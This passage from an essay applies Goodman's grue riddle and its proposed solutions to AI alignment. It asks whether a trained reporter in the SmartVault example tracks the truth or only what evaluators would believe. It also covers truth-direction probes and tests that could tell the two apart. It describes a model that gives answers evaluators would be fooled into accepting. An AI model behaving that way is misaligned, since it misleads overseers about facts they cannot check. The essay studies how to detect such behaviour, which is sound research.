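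The marble model explains how a learner finds out which properties vary within a group, once it has a list of properties to consider, but it does not solve Goodman's riddle. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that any such model needs a starting assumption at its highest level, and they hope only to make that assumption simple enough that nobody objects to it. Their learner also receives the marbles already sorted by color. If it received them sorted into grue and bleen, uniformly green bags examined before t would look uniformly grue, and it would learn with equal confidence that each bag is all grue or all bleen.

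### Whether history is a reason

Goodman's answer received little attention at first, as Howard Kahane remarked in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965). Kahane argued that Goodman's answer was no more adequate than the solutions Goodman had rejected. The most common complaint is that entrenchment only records a habit. People have always projected "green", but that does not seem to be a reason to think that the next emerald will be green.

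Every prediction about emeralds that people made with "green" and confirmed before t would have been just as successful with "grue". Anyone who defends "green" by saying that people kept projecting it because it worked would therefore have to assume that it is the right predicate to carry forward.

Goodman would not have made that argument. He was describing how people choose predicates, and he thought that a good description was all that anyone could have, as with the rules of logic. He later wrote that a way of classifying things is right because it is entrenched, rather than entrenched because it is right. This position is consistent, but it means that a community that had always projected grue would be right to expect blue emeralds after t. Most people would want a better reason than entrenchment for predicting the color of the next emerald. Goodman's theory also leaves open why people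 came to project green. Quine (1969) regarded entrenchment as a step toward a solution and looked for the explanation in similarity.

Another objection is that the theory privileges the vocabulary we happen to have. It favors the groupings that humans have found convenient, though it does not favor English over German, because predicates that apply to the same things share a track record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman's solution makes projectibility essentially a matter of the language we use and have used. Goodman accepted this as part of a more general view that there are many correct ways to describe the world, with no single description underlying them all.

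The record itself may also be ambiguous. People have applied the word "green" only to things they examined before t, so how do we know they meant green and not grue? Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about arithmetic in 1982. Someone who has only added small numbers might have used "plus" to mean an operation that agrees with addition for small numbers and always gives 5 for larger ones. Goodman assumed that we know which predicates people projected in the past. That assumption seems reasonable for colors but is more doubtful for truth.

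### Ranking truth and evaluator belief

In the 1,000-question example, entrenchment rules out nearly all of the 2^100 labelings that pass every check. One that it rules out agrees with T except on questions 917 and 950. Nobody has projected a predicate like that, but people project "correct" whenever they find that an almanac was right about several dates and trust it on the others.

B is harder to remove. The 900 checks support both "this reporter always gives the correct answer" and "this reporter always gives the answer that the evaluators would believe". They violate neither hypothesis, and 100 questions remain unchecked. The hypotheses conflict on the 30 questions in F. People have projected predicates about belief for as long as they have projected predicates about correctness. Magicians predict what an audience will think it saw, and teachers learn which mistakes to expect from next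 year's pupils. If neither predicate is much better entrenched than the other, both hypotheses are nonprojectible, like the two about the shop.

"Correct" may still have the longer record, since people probably rely on sources of information more often than they predict mistakes, although nobody has counted. The predicate "what these evaluators would believe after watching this footage" is new and very specific, but it can inherit entrenchment from "what people believe", just as "the correct answer about this vault" can inherit it from "correct".

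Kripke's puzzle makes the count harder to interpret. People decide that the almanac was right by coming to believe what it says, so someone could read the whole record of "correct" as a record of "what we will believe once we have looked". But people regularly say that something everyone believed was false. Doctors used to blame most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, then found that a bacterium causes many of them, and they did not conclude that the cause had changed. So people distinguish what is correct from what they believe at a given time. It is less clear that their past usage also distinguishes it from what they would believe after every inquiry they could make.

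Mistakes in the labels count against T even more under Goodman's rule than in the odds calculated earlier. The rule makes no allowance for noise, so a single wrong label caused by misleading evidence violates the hypothesis that the labels follow the truth.

Even if T clearly had the better track record, that would only help people choose which hypothesis about the reporter to adopt. Human habits do not determine what training produces, and the reporter's behavior may depend instead on how salient each labeling is in the model.

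A record of successes would be more informative than a record of use. Researchers could choose domains where they know answers that the evaluators don't, as in the experiment with blog posts. They could train a reporter in each and check its answers to the questions that fool the evaluators. In the marble model, each domain is a bag, each of these questions is a draw, and each correct answer is a black marble.

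Suppose the researchers tested twenty domains with several draws from each, and the reporter followed T throughout nineteen of them and B throughout one. If domains are almost perfectly uniform, each counts as roughly one observation. If the model starts with every value of β equally likely, the chance that the reporter follows T in a new domain is then (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 91 percent. If the domains had split ten to ten, the chance would be 50 percent. Even knowing that domains are uniform, the researchers would then need to score at least one draw from the new domain to learn whether the reporter follows T or B there.

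The 91 percent applies only if the new domain is drawn from the same population as the others. The domains that matter most differ from the twenty test domains because nobody knows their answers. Suppose a reporter gives the answers that the best-informed people would believe. Its predicate, "what experts believe," is also well entrenched, and it would match T in every test and depart from it only where even those people are fooled.

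Such tests could still give researchers good evidence that a reporter does not merely copy poorly informed evaluators. There is also no particular reason to expect a reporter trained on those evaluators' labels to give experts' opinions instead. But a language model could plausibly do so, since experts wrote much of the text it learned from.

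## Favoring properties that mark real similarity

People may project "green" because green things really are alike, whereas grue things are a mixture of green and blue ones. On this view, a property is fit for induction if the things that have it resemble one another, and people have long used the word "green" because of that resemblance. If correct answers resembled one another in a way that believed answers do not, similarity would also favor T over B without any further labels.

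### Quine on natural kinds

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) gives the same answer to Goodman's riddle and to a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. In Hempel's puzzle, a black raven is some evidence that all ravens are black. That statement is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is a non-black non-raven. If instances support generalizations, the leaf should also be evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. Quine's answer is that ravens form a *kind*, a group of things that are alike, and so do black things, but non-ravens, non-black things and grue things do not. For example, two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green.

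To use this as a test, we need to know what similarity is, and Quine could not find a satisfactory definition. We could say that A is more similar to B than to C if A and B belong together to more kinds, but this assumes we already know what kinds are. We could instead define a kind as a set whose members are more similar to one another than any outsider is to all of them. Goodman had already found a counterexample, the set of things that have at least two of the features red, round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of these features, and every outsider shares none of them with at least one member, yet nobody would call this set a kind.

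Quine turned to psychology. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. He argued that some such standard of similarity must be innate, because otherwise every new situation would be equally similar to every old one, and no creature could learn from experience. In his account, natural selection explains why the standard works as well as it does, since creatures whose standard leads them to false predictions tend to die before reproducing.

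People can also revise their standard of similarity. Color helped our ancestors choose food, but it matters little in most of science. Dolphins look like fish, but zoologists group them with mammals because that grouping supports many more predictions. Quine thought that a mature science no longer relies on a general notion of similarity, because it has more exact terms for what its objects have in common.

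This explains why people project green better than Goodman's account does, but it does little to justify the habit. Creatures that sorted things by grue and bleen would have eaten the same food and escaped the same predators before t. Natural selection therefore could not have favored green over grue, just as the gemologist's evidence cannot. Natural selection also favors habits that aid survival, whether or not they lead to accurate beliefs. For example, someone who treats every doubtful mushroom as poisonous will often be wrong but may live longer as a result.

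### Natural and gerrymandered properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought that similarity depends on the world and not on us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that for any set of actual and possible objects, there is a property of belonging to that set. "Grue" therefore names a property just as "green" does, and there are far more properties than anyone could use in a prediction. To say which of them matter, Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, distinguished properties by how *natural* they are. A few are perfectly natural, and sharing one makes things alike. Others are less natural, and the least natural are *gerrymandered*. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

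The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* recommends "arbitrary" rather than "artificial" as the opposite of "natural" in this sense, and explains that philosophers who use the term regard naturalness as objective. Lewis rejected the idea that a property is natural because human minds use it. On his view, unlike Goodman's, a community that had always projected grue would be making a mistake.

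It is unclear how anyone could find out which properties are natural. Some philosophers appeal to the success of science. They argue that predictions based on chemical elements work so well that it would be a miracle if the elements were an arbitrary way of grouping matter. But predictions based on grue-like counterparts of the elements would have been equally successful so far. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* raises a related doubt about quarks, the particles that make up protons. It is hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that our best theories use it. That reason is circular, because we were supposed to use naturalness to choose the concepts in those theories.

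Truth and evaluator belief are both far less natural than negative charge. The statements "cats are mammals", "7 is prime" and "the diamond is on the pedestal" are all true, but a different fact makes each one true, and they have little else in common. The statements that a group of evaluators would believe all produce the same reaction in those people, so one could argue that B is the more natural of the two. A defender of T could reply that truth explains more, since people who act on true statements about where the diamond is tend to find it, whoever they are. Both properties explain a good deal, and neither is arbitrary in the way that "correct, except on questions 917 and 950" is.

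### Green and grue as regions of a space

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, proposed in 1990 to describe similarity with geometry. In a *conceptual space*, each dimension stands for a quality such as hue, brightness or temperature. Each object is a point, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects are. A property is a region of the space. He proposed that a property is natural only if its region is *convex*, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in the region. If two shades count as green, for example, every shade between them should count as green too.

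We can test green and grue in a space with two dimensions, the wavelength of a stone's color and the date someone first examines it. Suppose all the stones are blue or green, with the border at 500 nanometers.

| | First examined before t | First examined after t |
|---|---|---|
| **Green (above 500 nm)** | green and grue | green |
| **Blue (below 500 nm)** | neither | grue |

Green fills the upper row, and grue fills two opposite corners. A stone of 540 nanometers first examined two days before t is grue, and so is a stone of 490 nanometers first examined ten days after t. The point halfway between them is 515 nanometers and four days after t. A stone at that point is green and was not examined before t, so it is not grue. The region for grue is therefore not convex. The region for green is convex, because the average of two wavelengths in the green band is also in the green band.

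Gärdenfors also gives a psychological reason to expect convex concepts. Suppose someone remembers only one typical example, or *prototype*, of each color, and sorts every new shade with the nearest prototype. The resulting regions are always convex. She has only a few points to remember, and she can work out each prototype by averaging a handful of examples. With two prototypes p and q, a point x is nearer to p exactly when

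2(p − q) · x > |p|² − |q|².

The border is a straight line halfway between the prototypes, or a flat surface if there are more than two dimensions. The kind of probe described earlier also has a flat border, so the statements it classifies as true always occupy a convex region of the activations.

Convexity is necessary but not sufficient for naturalness in this theory. In *What Are Natural Concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors describe it as an open question what distinguishes the regions that represent natural concepts from the others. They add criteria of good design. For example, the prototypes of different concepts should be easy to tell apart, and people should be able to learn a concept from a few examples.

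### The choice of dimensions

In *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, Täljedal objects that the choice of dimensions decides the result. If we label the rows of the table "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", grue fills a whole row and green fills two opposite corners. Gärdenfors had conceded that such a space is easy to construct. We therefore need a reason to prefer one pair of axes to the other, which is Goodman's original problem.

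The similarities among the colors do not help either. The standard color circle runs red, orange, yellow, green, blue, violet and back to red. Täljedal invents a full set of rival colors that trade places at t: green with blue, yellow with violet, and orange with red. This swap reflects the circle, so neighbors remain neighbors. Grue, for example, lies between bleen and "yellet" (yellow before t, violet afterwards) both before and after t. Any judgment about which colors resemble each other on a single day therefore fits both vocabularies. The two differ only on how colors before t compare with colors after t, and nobody can make that comparison yet.

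Gärdenfors replies that we are not free to choose the dimensions. Psychologists work them out from people's judgments about which things look alike, and those judgments depend on human biology. Gärdenfors and Stephens (2017), in *Induction and knowledge-what*, say that inductive inferences are possible because the world has shaped our cognitive faculties through evolution. Täljedal answers that grue is then rejected because its dimensions are illegitimate, and convexity has nothing to do with it. I think he is right about grue, though convexity still excludes properties such as "red or green" once the dimensions are fixed. But the argument for the dimensions is Quine's appeal to natural selection, and it has the same weaknesses.

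*A not-too-simple solution* offers a different reply based on measurement. Suppose someone measures a green stone's color and the time at almost exactly t, and both instruments are slightly imprecise. In terms of green and blue, her result is one unbroken range, in which the stone is green and the time is within a minute of t. In terms of grue and bleen, the same result splits into two ranges, because either the stone is grue and the time is just before t, or the stone is bleen and the time is just after. The paper assumes that a direct measurement always gives a single unbroken range. A room thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but it never reads "either 20 or 30". Green can therefore be measured directly, whereas grue has to be worked out from a color and a time.

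Green and grue also differ in practice long after t. Anyone can see that the emeralds in an old box are green, but nobody can tell whether they are grue without a record of when someone first examined them. This reply does not depend on vocabulary, because a device that detects grue needs a clock or a record whatever language its owner speaks. The paper does not treat convexity as enough, so it adds a measure of simplicity. Physics relies on some quantities that nobody can measure, and we can state a crude law with a long list of exceptions using only convex properties.

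The measurement reply is awkward when applied to truth and evaluator belief, however, because B is easier for evaluators to measure directly. They can find out what they would believe by looking at the evidence and noticing what they conclude. To find out the truth about a question in F, they would need evidence they do not have.

Täljedal also argues that some good predicates are not convex. "All men are mortal" is as sound an induction as any, but a mortal person is alive at first and dead later, so "mortal" is split in the same way as "grue". A fragile glass stays whole under a light blow and breaks under a heavy one. One could answer that fragility is convex on a different dimension, the force an object can withstand, but then the result again depends on the choice of dimensions.

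He even suggests that grue might be projectible. His version of grue applies to things that change from green to blue at t, so confirming that an emerald is grue requires looking at it before and after t, and seeing a green emerald once is no evidence that it is grue. This solution does not work for Goodman's definition, under which a green emerald examined before t is already grue.

### Concepts that different learners share

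The choice of dimensions is less of a problem in a trained model, because training determines the activations and researchers can measure which statements produce similar ones. Experiments can therefore help show whether truth or evaluator belief marks a real similarity in a given model.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward in 2021, predicts what such experiments will find. A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, matter to anything far away. According to the hypothesis, most of the world can be summarized this way, and very different learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries because they need them to make predictions. An AI system would then share many human concepts without being taught them. For example, the SmartVault's predictor would probably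 have a variable for the diamond's location, because the location summarizes the positions of countless atoms and affects later footage, and this would make a direct translator's task easier.

There is some evidence that learners find human concepts on their own. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of the model's 4,096 internal units came to track whether a review was favorable. On movie reviews, this unit alone predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers could control whether the model wrote praise or complaints by holding the unit at its highest or lowest value.

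This is only one concept in one model, and the image classifiers that Buckner discusses suggest the opposite, since they seem to use predictive patterns that people cannot see. The hypothesis may be wrong about a particular concept even if it is right about many others. And if it is right about truth, it probably applies to belief as well. Whether a guard believes the diamond is safe summarizes a lot of activity in her brain, and it affects what she writes in the log and whether she calls the police.

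### Truth as a direction

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the activations of language models, using simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. When they plotted the activations, the true and false statements formed separate clusters. One of their probes used the difference between the two clusters' average activations as its weights θ. This is essentially the prototype rule from Gärdenfors's theory, with one prototype for "true" and one for "false". Changing a running model's activations along this *truth direction* could make it treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, which suggests that the model actually uses the direction.

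The failures on "smaller than" and negated statements described earlier make it doubtful that a model has a single truth direction that works for every kind of statement. True statements seem to be alike in the activations of large models, but some of the resemblance researchers find in a narrow set of statements comes from something other than truth.

Convexity alone may exclude almost none of the rival labelings. Suppose a layer has 5,000 activations, which is realistic for a large model, and we plot the 1,000 questions as points in this 5,000-dimensional space. Unless the points are arranged in a special way, a flat border can separate the "true" answers from the "false" ones under *every* labeling. All 2^100 labelings that pass the checks are then convex, including the one with exceptions for questions 917 and 950.

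The prototype rule is stricter. If two of the 900 checked questions had the wrong labels, the averages would hardly move, and the probe would still put those two questions in the clusters they resembled. Such a probe cannot make exceptions for individual questions, so similarity does rule out arbitrary rivals, as long as we require distinct clusters and not just a border that fits.

### Belief as a direction

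Andreas used an invented encyclopedia to test whether a language model keeps track of what writers believe. A third of its authors believed one list of statements, a third believed another list, and the rest believed everything on both lists, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without author labels. A linear probe on the model's activations after the fifth statement identified an article's type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average activations for the first type of author, 89 percent of its output fitted that type's list.

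No statement in this encyclopedia is true or false apart from what its authors believe, so the model represented believers but not truth. Andreas argues more generally that if a model learns from people who disagree, we should not expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a given statement, because it has only the beliefs of the individual writers it is imitating. If so, a truth probe may have nothing to find in the model.

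I think this goes too far for large models. The small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained learned to separate true statements from false ones. It and Andreas's model both learned which statements go together. The data determined whether a model came to represent truth or an author's outlook, and real text contains both patterns.

Andreas gives an example in which a larger model seems to use both. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that she expected them to fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that she expected the ball to land first, then explained why she was wrong. Andreas chose this single example to illustrate his point, and he also shows the model making errors, but it is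 hard to produce such a passage without distinguishing what is true from what someone believes.

### When both are natural

If a layer has separate directions for truth and for evaluator belief, true statements lie on one side of a flat border and believed statements lie on one side of another, so both regions are convex. If the layer instead has directions for belief and for whether the question fools the evaluators, the true statements fill two opposite corners, like grue in the table, and the believed statements fill two opposite corners if the directions are for truth and for being fooled. Convexity therefore favors T or B only if the model represents one of them and not the other.

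If it represents both, a probe may still prefer one, because the two may differ in how strongly they affect the activations. Suppose that the two directions are at right angles. A statement's position changes by 1 along the truth direction if it is true, and by k along the belief direction if evaluators would believe it. On the checked questions, truth and belief always agree, so those statements lie at only two points: (1, k) if they are true and believed, and (0, 0) if they are false and disbelieved. The difference between the averages is (1, k), and the border passes through the midpoint. The probe therefore calls a statement at (a, b) true when

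a + kb > (1 + k²)/2.

The point (0, k) represents a false statement that evaluators would believe. The left side there is k², and the probe classifies the statement as true exactly when k is greater than 1. With k = 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.5, so the probe is wrong. With k = 1/2, the sides are 0.25 and 0.625, so it is right. The probe likewise misclassifies true statements that evaluators would reject exactly when k is greater than 1. It therefore agrees with B on every question if belief has the larger effect and with T on every question if truth does, but it scores 100 percent on the checked questions in both cases.

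This model is simplified, since real directions need not be at right angles and other features also affect the activations. But it shows that similarity can favor B over T. Similarity favors whichever feature is more salient, which may differ between models, layers and topics.

The experiments so far support excluding arbitrary rivals better than they support any claim about T and B. Most tests of truth directions use statements such as "cats are mammals", which are both true and widely believed, so success on them is equally good evidence for a direction that tracks what people commonly accept. The evidence about belief is also indirect, because it concerns authors and fictional characters rather than evaluators looking at incomplete evidence. Still, a model that can represent what Pat believes could plausibly represent what those evaluators would believe. One label-free probe followed a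 character's stated opinion instead of the truth, so other people's attitudes can be salient enough to mislead a method.

Researchers could estimate k from common misconceptions, where they know the right answer and most people get it wrong. But a model was probably trained on many corrections of well-known misconceptions, which could make truth more salient on those questions than on questions in F where nobody has corrected the mistake.

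## Favoring properties that do not depend on being checked

Examining an emerald does not change its color, but it can determine whether the stone is grue. If the gemologist had left one of her green emeralds in the ground until after t, it would have been green but not grue. Several philosophers think this is why grue is unfit for induction.

### Qualitative and locational predicates

Goodman claimed that whether a predicate is positional is "an entirely relative matter", because it depends on the vocabulary one starts with. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne disagreed, arguing from how predicates are tested instead of how they are defined. He pointed out that showing an object is green doesn't require establishing the date, whereas showing it is grue does. He called predicates like green *qualitative* and predicates like grue *locational*, or positional. He thought there are several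 ways to draw this distinction, depending on how narrowly one defines "qualitative", and that each is objective.

*Projectible predicates* (1969) turned the distinction into a rule. When two generalizations fit the observations equally well but make conflicting predictions, people should not project a positional predicate in preference to a qualitative one. The rule applies only to such conflicts, so it does not affect most ordinary reasoning. If every bottle someone has taken from a crate dates from 1998, she can reasonably infer that the others do too. "Dates from 1998" is positional because it refers to a particular year, but no qualitative predicate competes with it.

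*Prediction and predication* (1993) also disputes Goodman's claim, arguing that people cannot judge how entrenched a predicate is without relying on which things look alike. If that is right, entrenchment depends on similarity and is not an alternative to it.

Swinburne's test shows a real difference between green and grue. Green may be easier to test for, but that alone is no reason to expect untested emeralds to be green.

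### What would have happened to one emerald

The philosopher Frank Jackson offered a reason in 1975. He began with how people normally reason from a sample: all the Fs that are H have been G, so all Fs are G. Here H is something the observed cases have in common, such as having been examined. This reasoning can fail even with ordinary predicates. Someone who has seen lobsters only on dinner plates has seen only red ones, but she should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because the ones she saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. According to Jackson, the inference fails whenever we know that the observed Fs would not have been G without H.

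We can apply this to a single emerald in the gemologist's notebook, say number 417, which is both green and grue. Now suppose that the miners had overlooked it and nobody had examined it before t. The impurities that give the crystal its color would still have been there, so the stone would still have been green. But a green stone that nobody examines before t is not grue. Therefore:

- If nobody had examined stone 417 before t, it would still have been green.
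- If nobody had examined stone 417 before t, it would not have been grue.

The examined emeralds are grue only because someone examined them, much as the lobsters on the plates are red only because someone cooked them. Jackson's condition therefore blocks the inference to "all emeralds are grue" but allows the one to "all emeralds are green". A speaker of the grue language can make the same point by saying that an examined emerald would have been bleen if no one had examined it, so the argument doesn't depend on which words are basic. Arruda (2022), in *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo ‘grue’*, traces Jackson's solution to the complaint that the definition of "grue" links a stone's color to whether anyone has observed it.

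Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, uses almost the same condition to decide what counts as evidence, but thinks that Jackson's own use of it fails. Someone who tastes an emerald without noticing its color gains no evidence that emeralds are green. Someone who examines the color and accepts that the stone is green normally means that it is green whether or not anyone looks. Schramm therefore counts the observation as significant evidence that emeralds are green only if the observer also accepts that the stone would have been green unexamined. To use it as evidence that emeralds are grue, the observer would have to accept that the stone would have been blue unexamined. The observer cannot accept both claims, so the thousand emeralds confirm at most one of the two generalizations. This avoids confirming incompatible predictions, but Schramm does not try to show which claim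 about the unexamined stone the observer should accept.

### Samples that guarantee their own result

Jackson's condition permits some bad inferences. Goodman's word *emerose* applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses not examined before t. All the emeroses in the notebook are green, and they would still have been green if nobody had examined them. The condition therefore permits the conclusion that all emeroses are green, which implies that the unexamined roses are green.

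In 1980, Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition to require that the things in the sample would still have been both emeroses and green even if nobody had examined them. An emerald that nobody examined before t is not an emerose, so the revised condition blocks the inference. But the philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith found a variation that meets the condition. Suppose "emerose" applies to every emerald, examined or not, and to every unexamined rose. The emeralds in the notebook would have been green emeroses whether or not anyone examined them, yet no sample of examined emeroses could contain a rose.

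Godfrey-Smith, who took up Jackson's approach in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), treats such cases as the kind of sampling fault that statisticians already guard against. In his later account, an inference from a sample fails if the sampled things have the projected property because of a *confounder*, another property that the rest of the population may lack. The confounder is having been examined in the case of grue, and being an emerald in the case of emeroses.

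A pollster could make the same mistake without any invented words. Suppose she asks 1,000 people whether a pollster has ever interviewed them. All can truthfully say yes, but this is no evidence about anybody else, because the interview itself makes the answer yes. Interviewing more people would not help. Cameron argues in *Randomness and Mr. Goodman's Paradox* that any sample of objects we could encounter is biased in this way with respect to grue, and concludes that there is no paradox.

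Godfrey-Smith's account excludes too much, because it rules out some good inferences that have false conclusions. Crows are black because their feathers contain a dark pigment, which albino crows lack. Someone who has seen a hundred black crows and no albinos can reasonably conclude that all crows are black, even though she is wrong. But the pigment fits the description of a confounder, so the account would make her reasoning bad from the start.

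Another kind of predicate may escape all these conditions. Robert Schwartz objected to Godfrey-Smith with an example from Israel Scheffler. We list the examined emeralds by name and define a predicate that is true of a thing if it is on the list and green, or not on the list and blue. If the list only names stone 417, the stone would have satisfied the predicate even if it had stayed in the ground, because it is the same stone whether or not anyone examines it. Goodman's definition using "marble 100" works similarly.

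Wolfgang Freitag's theory suggests how to exclude such lists. Freitag holds that an observer cannot project a predicate if her evidence for it depends on another predicate that she cannot project. The observer believes that stone 417 satisfies the odd predicate partly because she knows that the stone is on the list. She cannot project "is on the list", because she knows that no unexamined emerald is on it, so she cannot project the odd predicate either. Her evidence that the stone is green does not depend on the list in this way. Christopher Dorst objects in *Bet Accepted* that Freitag tacitly relies on counterfactual claims that a grue-speaker would dispute.

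### Whether the counterfactuals beg the question

Adina Roskies had made a similar charge against Jackson in *Robustness and the new Riddle revived* (2008). Someone who projects grue could say that stone 417 would have been blue if nobody had examined it. It would then still have been grue but not green, so Jackson's condition would favor grue. Roskies argued that any way of establishing Jackson's version assumes what the grue-speaker denies.

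Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, answers that this symmetry differs from Goodman's. Everyone accepts that green is definable in terms of grue and bleen, so Goodman could use the definition without making any claim about emeralds. But anyone who thinks that stone 417 would have been blue must think that its color depends on whether someone looked at it before t. That is a physical claim, and what we know of physics and chemistry counts against it. Warren thinks it is fair to use this knowledge because people acquired it largely by looking for the best explanation of many different facts, and the inference about emeralds plays no special part in it. He admits that the full justification would be long, and Jackson reportedly said that a full defense of his own approach would take a very long book.

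Dorst also presses the charge by appealing to similarity between possible situations. Philosophers often evaluate a claim about what would have happened by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Grue things look alike to a grue-speaker, so he may think that a situation in which the unexamined stone is blue is more similar to the actual one than a situation in which it is green. He can agree with us about every actual emerald and still disagree about which possibilities are similar.

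Warren replies that such a person no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", so there is no real disagreement. Merely growing up with grue and bleen as basic words would not change what those words mean, because translation would leave the facts about unexamined stones unchanged. Warren also argues that the unusual notion of similarity would serve people badly. If t was the start of 2020, anyone who used that notion to predict that newly found emeralds would be blue has been wrong ever since.

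This example shows that the choice between the counterfactuals has practical consequences, but someone in 2019 could not have used the later emeralds as evidence. Before t, the case for Jackson's counterfactuals depends on our other knowledge. Some philosophers accept this, including Samir Okasha, who holds that which predicate a person may reasonably project depends on which counterfactuals she already believes. A grue-speaker with unusual enough beliefs could therefore reason well from a bad starting point.

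### How far the symmetry extends

A grue-speaker could object that our theories of color also rest on observations made before t, and could restate those theories in terms of grue. Norton (2003) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this objection either fails or becomes harmless.

Goodman's definitions of green and grue are symmetrical, but he needs the symmetry to extend to every fact that could help us choose between them, and normally it does not. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including color, but not properties such as grue. According to Norton, this fact about gems justifies the inference from some emeralds being green to all emeralds being green. He thinks that no rule of induction works everywhere, and that each good inference relies on facts about its own subject.

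The grue-speaker could restore the symmetry by rewriting all of science so that every fact about green has a counterpart about grue. But Norton thinks we would then have good reason to regard the two versions as different descriptions of the same facts. Physicists often treat matching descriptions this way. For example, Newtonian physics describes gravity by assigning a number, the potential, to each point in space. Adding the same amount to every number changes the description but not the motion of any object, because only differences in potential affect motion.

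Norton's main example is a universe that expands overnight. At time t, every length doubles, every process takes twice as long and every mass halves. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, and the quantum constant h is a mass times a length squared, divided by a time. The changes therefore cancel:

speed of light: 2 ÷ 2 = 1

h: ½ × 2² ÷ 2 = 1

Both constants keep their measured values, and no experiment would reveal the expansion. (Experiments with gravity would reveal it, so Norton asks us to imagine a world without gravity.)

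Norton uses "green#" to describe an emerald that reflects green light at 550 terahertz before t and infrared light at 275 terahertz after t. Our observations before t support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green#", but this is not a problem, because every clock and prism changes along with the emeralds. The two generalizations seem to describe the same world in different units, much as the same length can be given as 1 inch or 2.54 centimeters.

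One could also restore the symmetry by removing the facts that break it. Norton imagines emeralds in the shape of left hands, right hands and spheres. An emerald is *reft-handed* if it is right-handed and examined before t, or left-handed and not examined before t. In our world, a glove distinguishes the two predicates, because a glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits them all but may not fit every reft-handed emerald. To remove this fact, Norton has to put each emerald in a separate space, with nothing able to pass between them. Nothing then determines whether emeralds in different spaces have the same handedness, so "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" both mean only that no emerald is a sphere.

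Norton grants that he found no simple way to apply the exchange of green and blue to the whole of science, so the expansion is only an analogy for such an exchange. He also grants that a perfect match between two descriptions does not prove that they state the same facts, though anyone who thinks the facts differ must believe in a difference that neither description can express. Knowing that gems of one type share a color depends on further inductions in gemology and chemistry, so his argument does not justify induction. It does make it implausible that green and grue are on equal terms in our world.

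### Four situations in the vault

Jackson's original test does not separate truth from evaluator belief. Suppose evaluators checked a question about the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose camera may not show what has happened to the diamond, and established that the diamond was in place. If nobody had checked, "yes" would still have been the correct answer. B's label would also still have been "yes", because B is defined by what evaluators would believe if they saw the footage, whether or not they look. Neither labeling depends on whether a question was checked, so B, unlike grue, passes the test.

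Swinburne's test doesn't separate them either. People can find out whether the diamond is there without knowing what evaluators would believe, and vice versa.

But T and B do depend on different things, and we can distinguish them by changing one of those things at a time. T depends on the diamond, and B depends on the picture. To keep the example simple, assume that the evaluators have only the picture to go on and always believe it. There are four possible situations:

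| | Camera shows a diamond | Camera shows an empty pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond present** | T: yes, B: yes (checkable) | T: yes, B: no |
| **Diamond absent** | T: no, B: yes | T: no, B: no (checkable) |

The checked questions all come from the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the picture correctly shows whether the diamond is there. Even then, the picture alone is not enough to establish the answer, because a picture of a diamond is compatible with both cells in the left column. The people who establish the answer need another reason to trust the camera, such as that the weak AI running the vault could not have tampered with it unnoticed. In the other two cells, the evaluators believe the wrong answer, so those cells make up F.

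If a thief takes the diamond while the camera is working, the situation moves from the top left cell to the bottom right. T and B both change from "yes" to "no", so no number of such thefts can distinguish them. To tell them apart, we can compare the two cells in the left column, where the picture stays the same but the diamond disappears. T changes from "yes" to "no", while B stays at "yes". We can also compare the two cells in the top row. If the diamond stays but the picture changes to an old one of the empty pedestal, B changes and T does not.

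Suppose researchers had 20 pairs of cases from the left column, where both cases in a pair have the same picture but the diamond is present in only one. A reporter that follows T would get all 40 answers right, while one that follows B would answer "yes" every time and get exactly 20 right. A reporter that guessed at random would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting all 40 right. The researchers would learn more about T and B from these 20 pairs than from the 900 checked questions.

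Like the test domains described earlier, these pairs are useful only where researchers know facts that the evaluators don't. The thefts researchers can stage may also differ from those a capable AI would find.

More checks of the usual kind would not change the odds between T and B, and Godfrey-Smith's account helps explain why. Evaluators would believe the right answer to every checked question. If the reporter follows B, it answered these questions correctly because the evaluators would have been correct, so the evaluators' accuracy is a confounder.

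The useful counterfactual is therefore whether the reporter would still have answered correctly if the picture had been wrong about the diamond. A reporter that follows T would have, and one that follows B would not. Roskies's objection is more serious here than it was for emeralds. We have good general reasons to believe that an emerald's color does not depend on who looks at it, but we have no comparably well-tested theory of what a reporter would say if the picture were wrong. Assuming that it would still answer correctly means assuming that it follows T.

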